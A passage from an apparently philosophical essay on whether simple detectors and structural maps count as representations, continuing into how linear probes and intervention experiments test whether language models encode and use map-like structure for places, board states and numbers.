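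| Eye-position circuit | a continuous range | order and spacing along a line | high when the eyes move, none when they rest | none, since it controls the eyes | the eye muscles |
| Rat's place cells | very many | layout of places in two dimensions | probable but unproven | during pauses and rest | probably several, but little known |
| Satellite navigation | very many | a network of streets with lengths | high | for as long as the user likes | route-finding, spoken directions, arrival times |

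The examples rank differently from column to column. The oil light has the fewest states but a very flexible consumer, since the driver can stop, top up the oil or phone a garage. If a mechanic replaced the driver with a relay that cut the engine, the light would rank lowest in the last column, even though the light itself hadn't changed. The plant's clock and the eye-position circuit both rely on the order of their states, but only the clock works without contact with its target.

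One case is clearly further along than another only if it is at least as far along on every scale. Satellite navigation is clearly further along than the thermostat. But ranking the oil light against the thermostat requires deciding how many extra states make up for a less flexible consumer.

A case can also move along one scale without moving along the others. The thermostat with a look-up table would be more precise with a thousand positions instead of five, but it still wouldn't rely on the order of those positions. Nirshberg and Shapiro's springs differ only in their number of states, so even if the series had no break, it wouldn't show that detectors gradually come to depend on structure.

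### Different things called structure

Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, argues that philosophers have used "structural representation" for four different things.

- A structural map is a single vehicle whose parts match the parts of its target, as a paper map of Europe does.
- A structural simulation is a set of computational states that lead to one another as states of the target do. If a shop has 40 scarves and sells 3, its computer combines a state for 40 with a state for 3 to produce a state for 37.
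- A structural space is the whole range of states that a graded detector can be in, ordered as the conditions it detects are ordered.
- Structural dynamics is a match in time between the states a detector goes through and the conditions it detects.

Under this scheme, the oil light has only structural dynamics, while the thermostat also has a structural space. The eye-position circuit seems to be a simulation, since it adds each burst to its current level to get its next level. Satellite navigation contains a map. The place cells are harder to classify, because it is unclear whether the links between them count as an arrangement of parts.

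Facchin had argued that some detectors meet every condition for being a map. He now uses the scheme to say they don't, because no single state of a detector is structurally similar to its target. For example, a thermostat's strip at a given curvature doesn't have one part for each part of the temperature.

Although he also says that none of the four notions is a special case of another, his account implies that one is. He holds that every detector has structural dynamics but only graded detectors have a structural space, so everything with a structural space also has structural dynamics. The oil light and the thermostat therefore belong to one range, with the thermostat further along. A structural map isn't further along that range, because making a strip more sensitive gives it more possible states but no more parts.

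Artiga makes finer distinctions within a single notion. He starts with a loose definition that detectors typically meet and then adds requirements. Success must depend on relations among the states, some component must respond to those relations, the system must perform several kinds of operation on its states, and it must be able to perform them without current input driving it. He objects to the strictest definition, arguing that these features don't reliably go together.

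One of his examples is how the brain keeps track of which colour belongs with which shape when it processes the two in different areas. A speculative hypothesis is that cells fire in step when the features they represent belong to the same object, and that other cells respond to the timing. In an experiment Artiga describes, two cells in a macaque's visual cortex fired in step when a single bar crossed the parts of the visual field they responded to, but not when two bars did. If the hypothesis is right, the brain responds to a relation among cells, but that relation only ever means "same object".

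Bees seem to do something more complex when they look for food. A bee stores a snapshot of how the landmarks looked from a place where it fed, and later moves to reduce the difference between the snapshot and what it sees. In some models it does this by averaging and subtracting directions. These operations are fairly complex, but the bee needs the landmarks in view. A plant's clock works without current input, but it probably performs nothing like these calculations.

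Artiga compares the strictest definition of a map to the word "innate", which, according to Paul Griffiths, conflates being fixed in development, typical of a species and an intended outcome. A definition that requires every feature at once may likewise pick out a mixture rather than a natural kind. This is a good reason not to include every impressive feature of place cells in the definition of a map. The argument is weaker against someone who requires only that a system exploit structure and treats the other features as ways in which maps can vary.

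Artiga also suspects that place cells are a convincing example because they are used in the target's absence, not because of their structure. He reasons that structure can't make the rat's case special, since even dull cases like the cricket's ultrasound cell have it. But dull cases can also involve use in the target's absence. If a switch in a macaque's brain stayed on long after the macaque saw a rival grooming, it would be no more impressive than the cricket's cell. The rat seems special because it may combine the two, using the layout of places to work out a route before it sets off.

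### Firing pins and stomachs

Facchin points out that a gun's firing pin, which strikes the cartridge when someone pulls the trigger, meets Dretske's conditions for a detector. If the pin is touching the cartridge, it is more probable that someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin because its position depends on the trigger. If meeting these conditions is enough for representation, the pin represents the trigger.

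Facchin calls the resulting view panrepresentationalism: whatever reliably keeps in step with its surroundings represents them. He thinks such a view would fail to separate representations from other things, would have nothing to do with psychology in particular, and would explain nothing that an ordinary causal account doesn't. (People can also assign meanings as they please. A diner can let a mug stand for Napoleon, but then the mug's meaning comes from the diner, and Facchin sees no problem with that.)

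The name exaggerates a little, because Dretske's conditions imply that a great many devices and organs represent, not that everything does. They still exclude the tides, since nothing recruited the level of the sea to control behaviour by indicating where the moon is. Getting closer to everything requires dropping the condition about history. Tonneau notes that, with loose enough language, someone could say that the stomach represents a mathematical function, since mathematics can describe the sequence of its states during digestion. Tonneau thinks a good definition of representation must be weak enough to let some things represent but not so weak that representations turn up everywhere.

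Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that a map's similarity to its target is causally relevant to the system's success. Facchin replies that the pin's accuracy matters in the same way, since the less its position corresponds to the trigger's, the more the gun will fire at random. This seems right, so causal relevance to success doesn't exclude the pin and isn't enough to make something a representation.

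Facchin adds an example of beliefs that help because they are false. Psychologists have found that people tend to be too optimistic about the future, and that those who lack this bias tend to have poorer mental health. Facchin takes this to show again that the test of success isn't sufficient, and says that it is "surely" necessary. But optimistic beliefs are representations that fail the test, which is evidence that it isn't necessary. Defenders of the test could reply that false beliefs help only when combined with true ones. For example, someone who overrates her chances at a job interview still has to be right about where it is.

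### What the word adds

Another way to judge a supposed representation is to ask what calling it one adds to the explanation of success and error. *Representation Re-construed* takes a similar approach to Ramsey's challenge. It sets out when describing something as a representation serves a special explanatory purpose, and concedes that this tells us more about the person describing it than about the thing itself.

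Suppose someone drops a worn gun, and the jolt drives the firing pin into the cartridge and fires it. One could add that the pin misrepresented the trigger as pulled, but a gunsmith would learn nothing new from this.

The word "representation" is slightly more useful for a thermostat. When a candle under the thermostat's strip keeps the furnace off in a cold room, the strip bends as a warm strip should. Its state is an error only when compared with the temperature of the room. Making that comparison lets us group the candle with other faults, such as sunlight falling on the thermostat, and see that they share a remedy, which is to keep local heat away from the strip. Still, one could make the same point by saying that the strip no longer indicates the room's temperature.

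The phone whose map showed the street from the bridge to the station as 500 m long, when it was 300 m, sends the walker the long way round. If it assumes a walking speed of 4 km an hour, it also overestimates the walk by three minutes. And if it recommends a taxi for anything over 400 m, it recommends one for a walk of four and a half minutes. An engineer could trace each mistake through the circuits separately, but one error of content, that the street is 500 m long, explains all three and lets us predict the same error in any new feature that uses the distance. People gave this map its meaning, but the same reasoning would apply to a brain in which several processes used one stored distance.

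Calling a state a representation tends to add more when several consumers use the state, and when an error involves more than a break between the state and its immediate cause. Representing need not come in degrees just because these conditions do. An average is more informative about a thousand incomes than about two, but it is an average in exactly the same sense in both cases.

### Degrees of richness and degrees of status

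Much of the talk about degrees concerns only how much a state can express, not whether it represents at all.

Richness is easy to measure in simple cases. A vehicle that distinguishes n equally likely conditions can carry log₂ n bits of information. That is 1 bit for the oil light, about 2.3 bits for a gauge with five positions, and about 13.6 bits for a map that distinguishes the 12,346 possible layouts of eight junctions. These figures don't show where representation begins, or that the oil light is less of a representation than the map, any more than the length of a one-word note shows that it is less of a message than a long letter.

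Morgan takes this view, and so accepts that simple things can represent. A drawback is that calling the oil light's state a representation may explain very little. Defenders of the view must also either accept that the firing pin represents or find a condition that excludes it. Shea's requirement that a system respond to a range of inputs would exclude it.

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, consider treating representational status as a matter of degree. Maps would then qualify as representations because their structure is rich enough, while some detectors would fall short. They cite Rutar and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that structural similarity and decoupling both come in degrees. For example, a system can have finer-grained states or depend less on outside stimulation. Lee and Calder accept that there would be borderline cases,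 but point out that many useful concepts have them.

That last point is right, but gradual conditions don't have to produce a gradual status. Height is gradual, yet if a ride has a minimum height of 140 cm, each child is either tall enough or not. Because there are several scales, a graded status would also need a rule for combining them. Suppose one device scores 2 for the complexity of its relations and 4 for decoupling, while another scores 3 and 1. If the scales count equally, the first device is ahead by 6 to 4. If relations count four times as much, the second is ahead by 13 to 12. Without agreed weights, "more of a representation" has a clear meaning only when one case is ahead on some scale and behind on none.

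### Which detectors count?

Morgan and Facchin drew opposite conclusions from the overlap between detectors and maps, because Facchin was already sure that detectors don't represent. Artiga describes the conflict as a tension among three claims: structural representations are paradigm cases of representation, detectors are not, and detectors are structural representations. At least one of these claims must be rejected, but the definitions alone don't determine which.

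Facchin's original conclusion covers only maps as Gładziejewski defines them, and it assumes that detectors fail Ramsey's challenge. One objection is that a test that nothing passes is probably a bad test. Facchin answers that other candidates may still pass, such as the states a computer uses to stand for the numbers it is calculating with.

Facchin's later correction weakens the argument more than this objection does. If detectors aren't structural maps, we can't infer anything about structural maps from detectors' failure to represent. The smoke alarm's capacitor doesn't support the argument either, because its charge is a single quantity with no arrangement of parts. Facchin still describes himself as an anti-representationalist, and the argument may work against looser notions such as structural dynamics, but he needs a new argument against maps. Anyone who denies representations in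 general would also have to explain, without mentioning content, why one wrong distance in a map leads to several related mistakes.

Ramsey and Gładziejewski keep a strict threshold for representation, which Gładziejewski spells out in four conditions. If a state meets them, its content probably explains something, because a system that uses the state when the target is absent can make mistakes that no present stimulus explains.

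The condition that the system must be able to detect its own errors is harder to justify. Facchin objects that adding an error-checking circuit to the smoke alarm leaves the capacitor working just as it did before, so it is unclear why the addition should turn it into a representation. A thing can gain a status without changing inside, as a marked ballot paper becomes a vote when someone puts it in the box, but someone still has to explain why error-checking confers this status. Facchin finds no reason in Gładziejewski's work except that the condition keeps out counterexamples. He also points out that a system may detect only a practical failure. A walker who ends up in the wrong street knows that something has gone wrong, but not whether the map was wrong or she misread it.

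Defenders of strict accounts could instead add a fifth condition. Lee and Calder think this is possible but know of no good candidate. They would rather specify the existing conditions more precisely, or accept that some detectors meet them. They argue that accepting this wouldn't make representation trivial, because those detectors are far more complex than a single neuron that fires in response to a stimulus. This seems reasonable, but the simplest detectors might still represent in some other way, since Lee and Calder offer their conditions as sufficient, not necessary.

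Miłkowski wants to admit several kinds of representation. He objects that Gładziejewski argues for structural representation by elimination from Ramsey's list of four types, and that this list is incomplete. It leaves out spoken language, animal signals, simple states that regulate action, and inner states that point to other inner states. Rejecting a few rivals therefore can't show that structural representation is the only kind.

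Miłkowski doesn't count every detector as a representation, though. He holds that representing is a function of mechanisms that use information to regulate other mechanisms, can correct the information or find errors in it, and allow inferences about what it concerns. Detectors can take part in such mechanisms when there is more than one source of information. Suppose a heating system has three thermometers in one room and acts on the middle reading. If they read 18°, 18° and 25°, it acts on 18°. A natural explanation of why it does well to disregard the third thermometer is that this thermometer is wrong about the room. A firing pin isn't compared with other sources of information in this way. The thermometer example gives Miłkowski's pluralism some support, though he leaves his full defence of detectors for another article.

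Rupert's *Representation and mental representation* (2018) defends detectors by building on Dretske's account of how content can explain behaviour. A farmhand might have a brain state that occurs when there is a cow in the barn, and sometimes when there is a horse. Fetching the milking stool is useful when the animal is a cow, so learning strengthens the connection between the state and that action. Later, the state's physical properties are enough to set the farmhand moving, but its past link with cows explains why it leads to fetching a stool and not a saddle. If a horse triggers the state, the same history explains why the farmhand brings the wrong equipment.

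This gives content an explanatory role without appealing to maps. But a gunmaker's reasons explain the firing pin in a similar way, so Rupert needs further conditions. He proposes that a detector is a mental representation when it meets three conditions. It must belong to a system whose workings explain intelligent behaviour. It must help to guide that behaviour partly because of what it detects. And its role must depend on distinctively cognitive processing, such as learning to replace a long chain of problem-solving rules with a single rule. Rupert takes no position on whether detectors outside minds represent, so the firing pin might count as a representation of some sort, but not as a mental one.

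Facchin objects that Rupert never says what makes processing distinctively cognitive. It can't be that only minds do it, because predictive coding, which some neuroscientists regard as central to how brains work, began as a way of compressing data. This is a fair criticism of the third condition, but the other two already exclude the pin, since a gun doesn't behave intelligently. The harder cases are systems that do something like intelligent work without clearly having minds. One of Rupert's own examples of cognitive processing is backpropagation, which adjusts the connections in an artificial neural network to reduce its errors. Engineers use it to train networks for many tasks, so the third condition might not exclude a detector inside a spam filter.

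## What does a successful probe show about a neural network's states?

Researchers can record every number inside an artificial neural network, but the numbers aren't labeled. To find out whether they carry information about some property of the input, such as a city's location, researchers train a probe, a separate and much simpler model that predicts the property from the network's internal state. Researchers often conclude from accurate predictions that the network represents the property, although a probe can predict cities' coordinates accurately even when nothing in the network is arranged like a map.

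### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 family (2023) has 4,096 activations per token. We can picture this list as a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes two common hypotheses about these vectors. One is that networks encode features as directions, so we can measure a feature by how far a vector extends in its direction. The other, called superposition, is that networks encode several features at once by adding their vectors.

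A linear probe measures how far a vector extends in one direction. If x is the list of activations for a city's name, then:

predicted latitude = w · x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and w · x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If there were only two activations, 3 and 1, with weights 12 and 4, and b were 2, the prediction would be 36 + 4 + 2 = 42°. Training chooses the w and b that make the squared errors small across many cities with known latitudes. It usually also penalises large weights, a method called ridge regression. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a city is in Africa, the probe turns the same kind of sum into a probability.

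Researchers then score the probe on cities that they left out of its training. For coordinates, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A yes-or-no probe seems suited to finding a detector, and a probe for coordinates to finding a map. Plots of the predicted coordinates often show recognisable continents, but those shapes may come from the coordinates that researchers supplied to train the probe.

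### A hundred cities with no map

Suppose a network has a vector for each of 100 cities, and each vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other 99. Any two vectors are then √2, or about 1.41, apart, so Cairo's vector is as far from Alexandria's as from Lima's. Like the numbers on football shirts, the vectors identify the cities but don't put them in any order.

A linear probe can still fit every latitude exactly. Call the vectors e₁ to e₁₀₀, multiply each by its city's latitude, and add them up:

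w = lat₁e₁ + lat₂e₂ + … + lat₁₀₀e₁₀₀

The product of a vector with itself is 1, and its product with any other is 0, so w · e₁ = lat₁, w · e₂ = lat₂, and so on. Another set of weights does the same for longitude. Plotting the results would give a perfect map of the 100 cities. If someone shuffled the coordinates among the cities, the probe would fit the shuffled coordinates exactly too.

If we leave Lima out of the training, the other 99 cities provide no evidence about what the weight in Lima's direction should be, and the penalty on large weights sets it to zero. Without the constant b, the probe then puts Lima at 0° latitude and 0° longitude, in the sea off West Africa. With the constant, it puts Lima at the average position of the other cities.

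Whether a held-out test reveals this problem depends on what researchers hold out. A probe tested on new sentences about the same 100 cities would pass if each city kept its vector. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, describe a case that is harder to catch. A network might have one direction for each country, shared by all its cities. A probe could then learn each country's average position and assign it to any new city in that country. It could score well, although the network would record only which country each city was in.

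| What the network has | New sentence, familiar city | New city, familiar country | New country | Distances between vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direction for each city | right | wrong | wrong | all the same |
| A direction for each country | country's average | country's average | wrong | depend only on whether the country is the same |
| A direction for latitude and one for longitude | right | right | right | grow with the difference in coordinates |

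### Random labels

Language researchers had already met the problem of familiar items, because most words in a test set also occur in the training set. A probe for parts of speech might just memorise each word's usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang subtracted accuracy on this control task from accuracy on the real one, and called the difference selectivity.

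A linear probe trained on ELMo, an early language model, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A more flexible probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Although the probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, the flexible probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could have learned almost any labelling.

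*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still presents selectivity as a way to interpret probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task's random labels are too unlike language. The task makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. This is a fair reason not to treat selectivity as an exact measure of what a network encodes, but a low value is still a useful warning.

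A control also has to match the shortcut researchers are worried about. If a network has one direction per country, a linear probe will fail when each city gets random coordinates, because cities in the same country share a vector. The probe for real coordinates will therefore look selective, even though the network has no map. A better control would give each country a random position and move its cities there together. A probe that relied only on country membership would do just as well with these positions as with the real ones.

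*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would help the model when copied into an attempt to answer directly. States from earlier in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe might have succeeded just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 of their main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

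### Measuring the arrangement without coordinates

Researchers can also avoid supplying the map by first measuring the distances between a network's states and then comparing them with real distances. The 100 perpendicular vectors would fail this test. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that distances between a model's states for places correlate strongly with distances on the map, as do the corresponding angles. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) clustered similar states and checked whether each cluster covered a compact region. The clusters stayed largely fragmented when the model had learned locations by grid identifiers that encoded no relations between cells.

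A probe can succeed and still leave much unknown about how a network's states are arranged. Park (2026) makes this point in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, writing that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for". Park trained small networks to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The networks received arbitrary codes for the cities and never saw coordinates. A linear probe could recover coordinates from most of the networks, but their states were arranged very differently. A network trained only on distances had states arranged in threads, while one trained only on compass directions had states in fragmented clusters.

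Park also trained a network on all seven kinds of question. Principal component analysis of its states, which finds the directions in which they vary most without using coordinates, produced a recognisable map of the world. This is much better evidence of a map-like arrangement than a probe's accuracy is. But it doesn't show that the network uses the arrangement, since overlapping detectors can produce one automatically.

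The arrangement may also reflect something other than location. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) studied models that find paths on small grids. In one, a probe found the two coordinates along perpendicular directions. Elsewhere, squares clustered by the moves available from them rather than by location.

### Place and time in Llama 2

In the best-known attempt to find a map in a language model, Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama 2 models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. The probe for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reached an R² of 0.911 on places left out of training. R² was 0.864 for places in the United States, but only 0.359 for places in New York City, many of them obscure. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died (0.835), when songs,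 films and books came out (0.885), and when newspaper headlines appeared (0.746). More flexible probes did little better.

To test the worry about countries, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one whole country at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right position. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century raised the error only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.119.

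This is evidence against a separate, unrelated direction for every country. But Gurnee and Tegmark consider it weak evidence for a map, because the model might have features for larger regions. A probe trained on Tanzania and Uganda, for example, could place Kenya roughly correctly if cities in all three shared an "East Africa" feature.

Later work makes the high scores look less impressive. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the test for world places with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on which other words tend to occur near it, and don't process the name in context. These vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with about 0.88 for the smallest Llama 2 model. Similar vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which separate places that share a name, reached 0.79. Placing every city at the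 average position of its true country gave 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the Llama 2 probes.

A score of 0.9 on world coordinates is therefore weak evidence that a model has any layout within countries. Barenholtz found that the small Llama 2 model's predictions correlated only weakly with true positions within countries (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude). But when Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the country and trained a fresh probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. So the activations contain some of the layout within countries, but a probe trained on the whole world mostly misses it, perhaps because it can reduce its errors much more by getting the country right than by placing things correctly within it.

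Barenholtz also held out whole continents, and every representation then did worse than guessing the average position. This test may be too strict for longitude. Even if a model's states formed a perfect globe, longitude would jump from 180° east to 180° west where the globe itself is continuous, so no linear probe could match it all the way round. But height above the plane of the equator would still track latitude closely on every continent. The small Llama 2 model's R² for latitude was −0.22, so its states don't seem to form a globe that a linear probe can read the same way everywhere.

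Barenholtz contrasts a representation of the world with associations among words. These aren't strictly alternatives, because nearby places share languages, institutions and neighbours, so their names tend to appear with similar words. A map made from those associations could still be a map, just as a surveyor can draw a map from other people's notes. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* raises a more serious worry, that the match between a model's states and geography might be a by-product of a match with patterns in text, and that the match with text might explain the model's success.

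Modell's results suggest that latitude and longitude may not be the features that Llama 2 encodes most clearly. Modell built a probe that doesn't start with coordinates but learns which features of a place are easiest to read, and applied it to 17,381 of Gurnee and Tegmark's US places. At every layer, the best feature was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. The places seemed to lie on a surface that bends through many dimensions. When Modell rotated the axes to make each feature as localised as possible, many picked out individual US states, as a detector for one state might.

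Rotating the axes of the activation space changes the coordinates of points on the surface but not the distances between them. The same activations can therefore be described as a set of state detectors or as one curved map, and their arrangement gives no reason to prefer either description.

### A map or two gauges?

Suppose a network did have a direction u for latitude and a perpendicular direction v for longitude, both of length 1:

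x = lat · u + lon · v

If one city is at 10° north and 20° east, and another is at 13° north and 24° east, their vectors are √(3² + 4²) = 5 units apart. This doesn't by itself show that the network represents the distance between the cities, because separate readings of latitude and longitude already have the geometry of a map. A ship could have one dial for latitude and another for longitude, and nothing on board would depend on that distance until someone combined the readings.

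The details of the geometry can still be informative. Ten degrees of longitude is about 1,110 km at the equator but only about 560 km at 60° north. If a network's states worked like two simple gauges, one for latitude and one for longitude, two cities separated by 10° of longitude would be 10 units apart at both latitudes. If the states were arranged by real distance, the northern pair would be closer together. Places at 179° east and 179° west should also be close, since longitude wraps around and they are only 2° apart. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) looked for this loop in a model's vectors for place names. One comparison gave a correlation of 0.931, which suggests that the vectors may capture the loop, though using actual distances between places gave nearly the same result.

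For Mallory, even a perfect match with real distances wouldn't settle the question. *Formats of representation in large language models* distinguishes three formats. In a nominal format, relations among the vehicles match nothing relevant in the world, as with the 100 perpendicular vectors. In an analog format, they do match something relevant. Like Shea, Mallory calls a format structural only if the network also has operations that use those relations. Adding dimensions to an analog format doesn't add such operations, so latitude and longitude directions could remain two separate gauges.

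Maley, who equates structural and analog representation, would presumably call the pair a simple map. Mallory's classification seems more useful here, because it separates a network that only reads off one city's coordinates from one that compares two cities. It also implies that the number of coordinates doesn't matter. A network that decided whether Oslo was north of Rome by comparing their positions along u would be using structure, even if it had no longitude direction.

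Mallory points out that language models have a way to compare vectors. Their attention heads, which pass information between tokens, multiply vectors together much as a probe multiplies activations by weights. This shows that a model could compare the vectors for Oslo and Rome, but not that any head compares them by location.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

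A successful probe shows only that a network's activations carry information about the property being probed. Suppose half the cities in a test are in Africa, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given city is African. If a probe's average loss, a measure of how uncertain or wrong its predictions are, is 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the answer. A better probe might show that they carry more. Finding out whether the network uses any of this information requires experiments that change the activations.

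Harding includes misrepresentation as a condition because it can explain mistakes. If a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, for example, a researcher might suggest that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025), however, leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, arguing that it explains nothing alone, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers a separate condition redundant for its own purposes.

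None of these conditions requires a map. The 100 perpendicular vectors carry complete information about the cities' latitudes, and would still do so if the cities swapped vectors. If the network used that information and could sometimes be wrong, it would meet all of Harding's conditions without any useful order among its states. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat carrying information and matching the world's structure as separate conditions, and argue that language models meet both. Researchers would need something like the rearrangement test to show that a network relies on a map.

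## How can one tell whether a network uses the structure a probe finds?

The relations among a language model's internal states may match relations in the world without the model using the match. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams argues that such a match gives the states representational content only if the model exploits it in a way that explains the model's success at its task. Williams adapts this condition from Shea and splits it into two requirements. Causal sensitivity requires later processing to respond to the relations among the states. Success relevance requires the model's performance to depend on how closely those relations match the ones in the world.

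As evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who asked language models for the capitals of countries. In certain layers, a model added a vector to its current state, which changed its likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same vector to a state that would have produced "China", the answer shifted towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Still, one vector worked for many countries, which suggests that the displacement from a country to its capital matters, not only the position of each.

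Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing success relevance. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on two language models, then pushed the models' internal states along the directions the probes found. Pushing the state for a city away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at completing sentences such as "Tokyo is located in the country of", while pushing it towards them helped only a little.

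This isn't yet evidence of a map, because naming a city's country doesn't require knowing where in the country the city is. The models might also be exploiting a match with patterns of word use rather than with geography. Williams proposes strengthening or weakening each match separately to see which change affects success more. That requires cases where word use and geography differ. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

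The standard for success also depends on how developers trained the model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about which word people were likely to write next. Williams argues that a model trained only to predict text should be judged on predicting the likely next word, and that truth becomes the standard only after further training on people's judgements of its answers. By this reasoning, Chen and colleagues used the wrong standard when they scored two text-prediction models on whether their answers were true. Williams concludes that a language model could represent the world through a structural match, but that the evidence so far is only suggestive.

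### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more confident that some language models have states that represent the world. On their account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and training selected the state because it carries that information. The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. A model trained on human writing likewise gets information about the world from people.

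The selection can come from training on pairs of answers in which human judges have marked one as more accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if this training strengthens some internal states because they help to produce accurate answers, those states have the function of tracking the facts, even if they sometimes fail to do so. They also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can have the same effect in limited domains.

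It is less clear that this training selects for truth. Judges can reward only answers they believe, so if most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour that answer. A similar difficulty arose over whether the frog's fly cell represents flies or dark specks. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers rely on judges' beliefs only because most of those beliefs are true.

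After their paper's final publication, Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their account on a philosophy blog. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also select the internal states of simple industrial controllers because they guide successful behaviour. This is much the same worry as the firing-pin one, and it arises because their account closely resembles Dretske's account of detectors. Like Harding's conditions, their account doesn't require any useful order among a network's states, so meeting it doesn't show that the network has a map.

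### Editing an Othello board

One of the earlier experiments on whether a network uses such structure involved Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of each other's discs. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of games, and found that its internal states encoded the positions of the discs. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Nanda and colleagues (2023) then identified directions in the network's activations that marked a square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. When they edited the activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the network predicted moves that fit the edited board.

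A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. Suppose that, of three squares in a row, the first is empty, the second holds an opponent's disc and the third holds the player's own. The player may move to the empty square. If an experimenter changes the middle disc to the player's own, that line no longer makes the move legal.

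If the network's prediction changes accordingly, the network is using its record of the middle square. But the edit doesn't show that the network uses relations among its states. If someone pushes the five-position thermostat strip from its 18° position to its 20° position, the look-up table and the proportional heater both respond as if the room were at 20°. Replacing one state with another shows what each state does, but it doesn't change their order, so it can't show whether the order matters.

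Legal moves in Othello depend on which squares are in line, so something in the network must connect the right squares. But 64 separate detectors would be enough if the network had learned each useful combination individually.

### Adding with clock hands

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

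In all three models, the states for numbers seem to lie roughly on a generalised helix. Part of the state moves along a line as the number grows, while other parts go round circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as if turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the mark for 5, the last digit of 15. On a dial with a hundred marks, the same numbers are at 25.2° and 28.8°, which add up to 54°, the mark for 15.

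If the models do add like this, they meet Gallistel's strict requirement that an operation on symbols match an operation in the world. The order of the marks would then matter. If someone swapped 3 and 7 on the ten-mark dial, adding 7 and 8 would turn the hand to 36°, and the answer would end in 1 instead of 5.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum, replaced its state for the first number with a state for a different number, and measured how much this raised the score for the answer to the sum with the new number. The network's actual state for the new number raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer, and the helix's approximation of that state raised it by 7.21. A polynomial approximation with as many terms raised it by only 3.09.

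They also fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and that helix had no causal relevance. This differs from the rearrangement test because they scrambled the numbers in their own description, not the states in the network. The result supports the view that the states are arranged in something like a helix, because a helix fitted to the wrong order doesn't describe them.

The evidence is weakest for the addition itself. A few of GPT-J's middle layers seem to combine the two numbers' helices into one for the answer, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how. They suspect that the layers use identities such as

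cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

If so, the network relies on the order of its states. But it might have learned many combinations of numbers separately and still produce answers arranged in a helix.

### Counting characters

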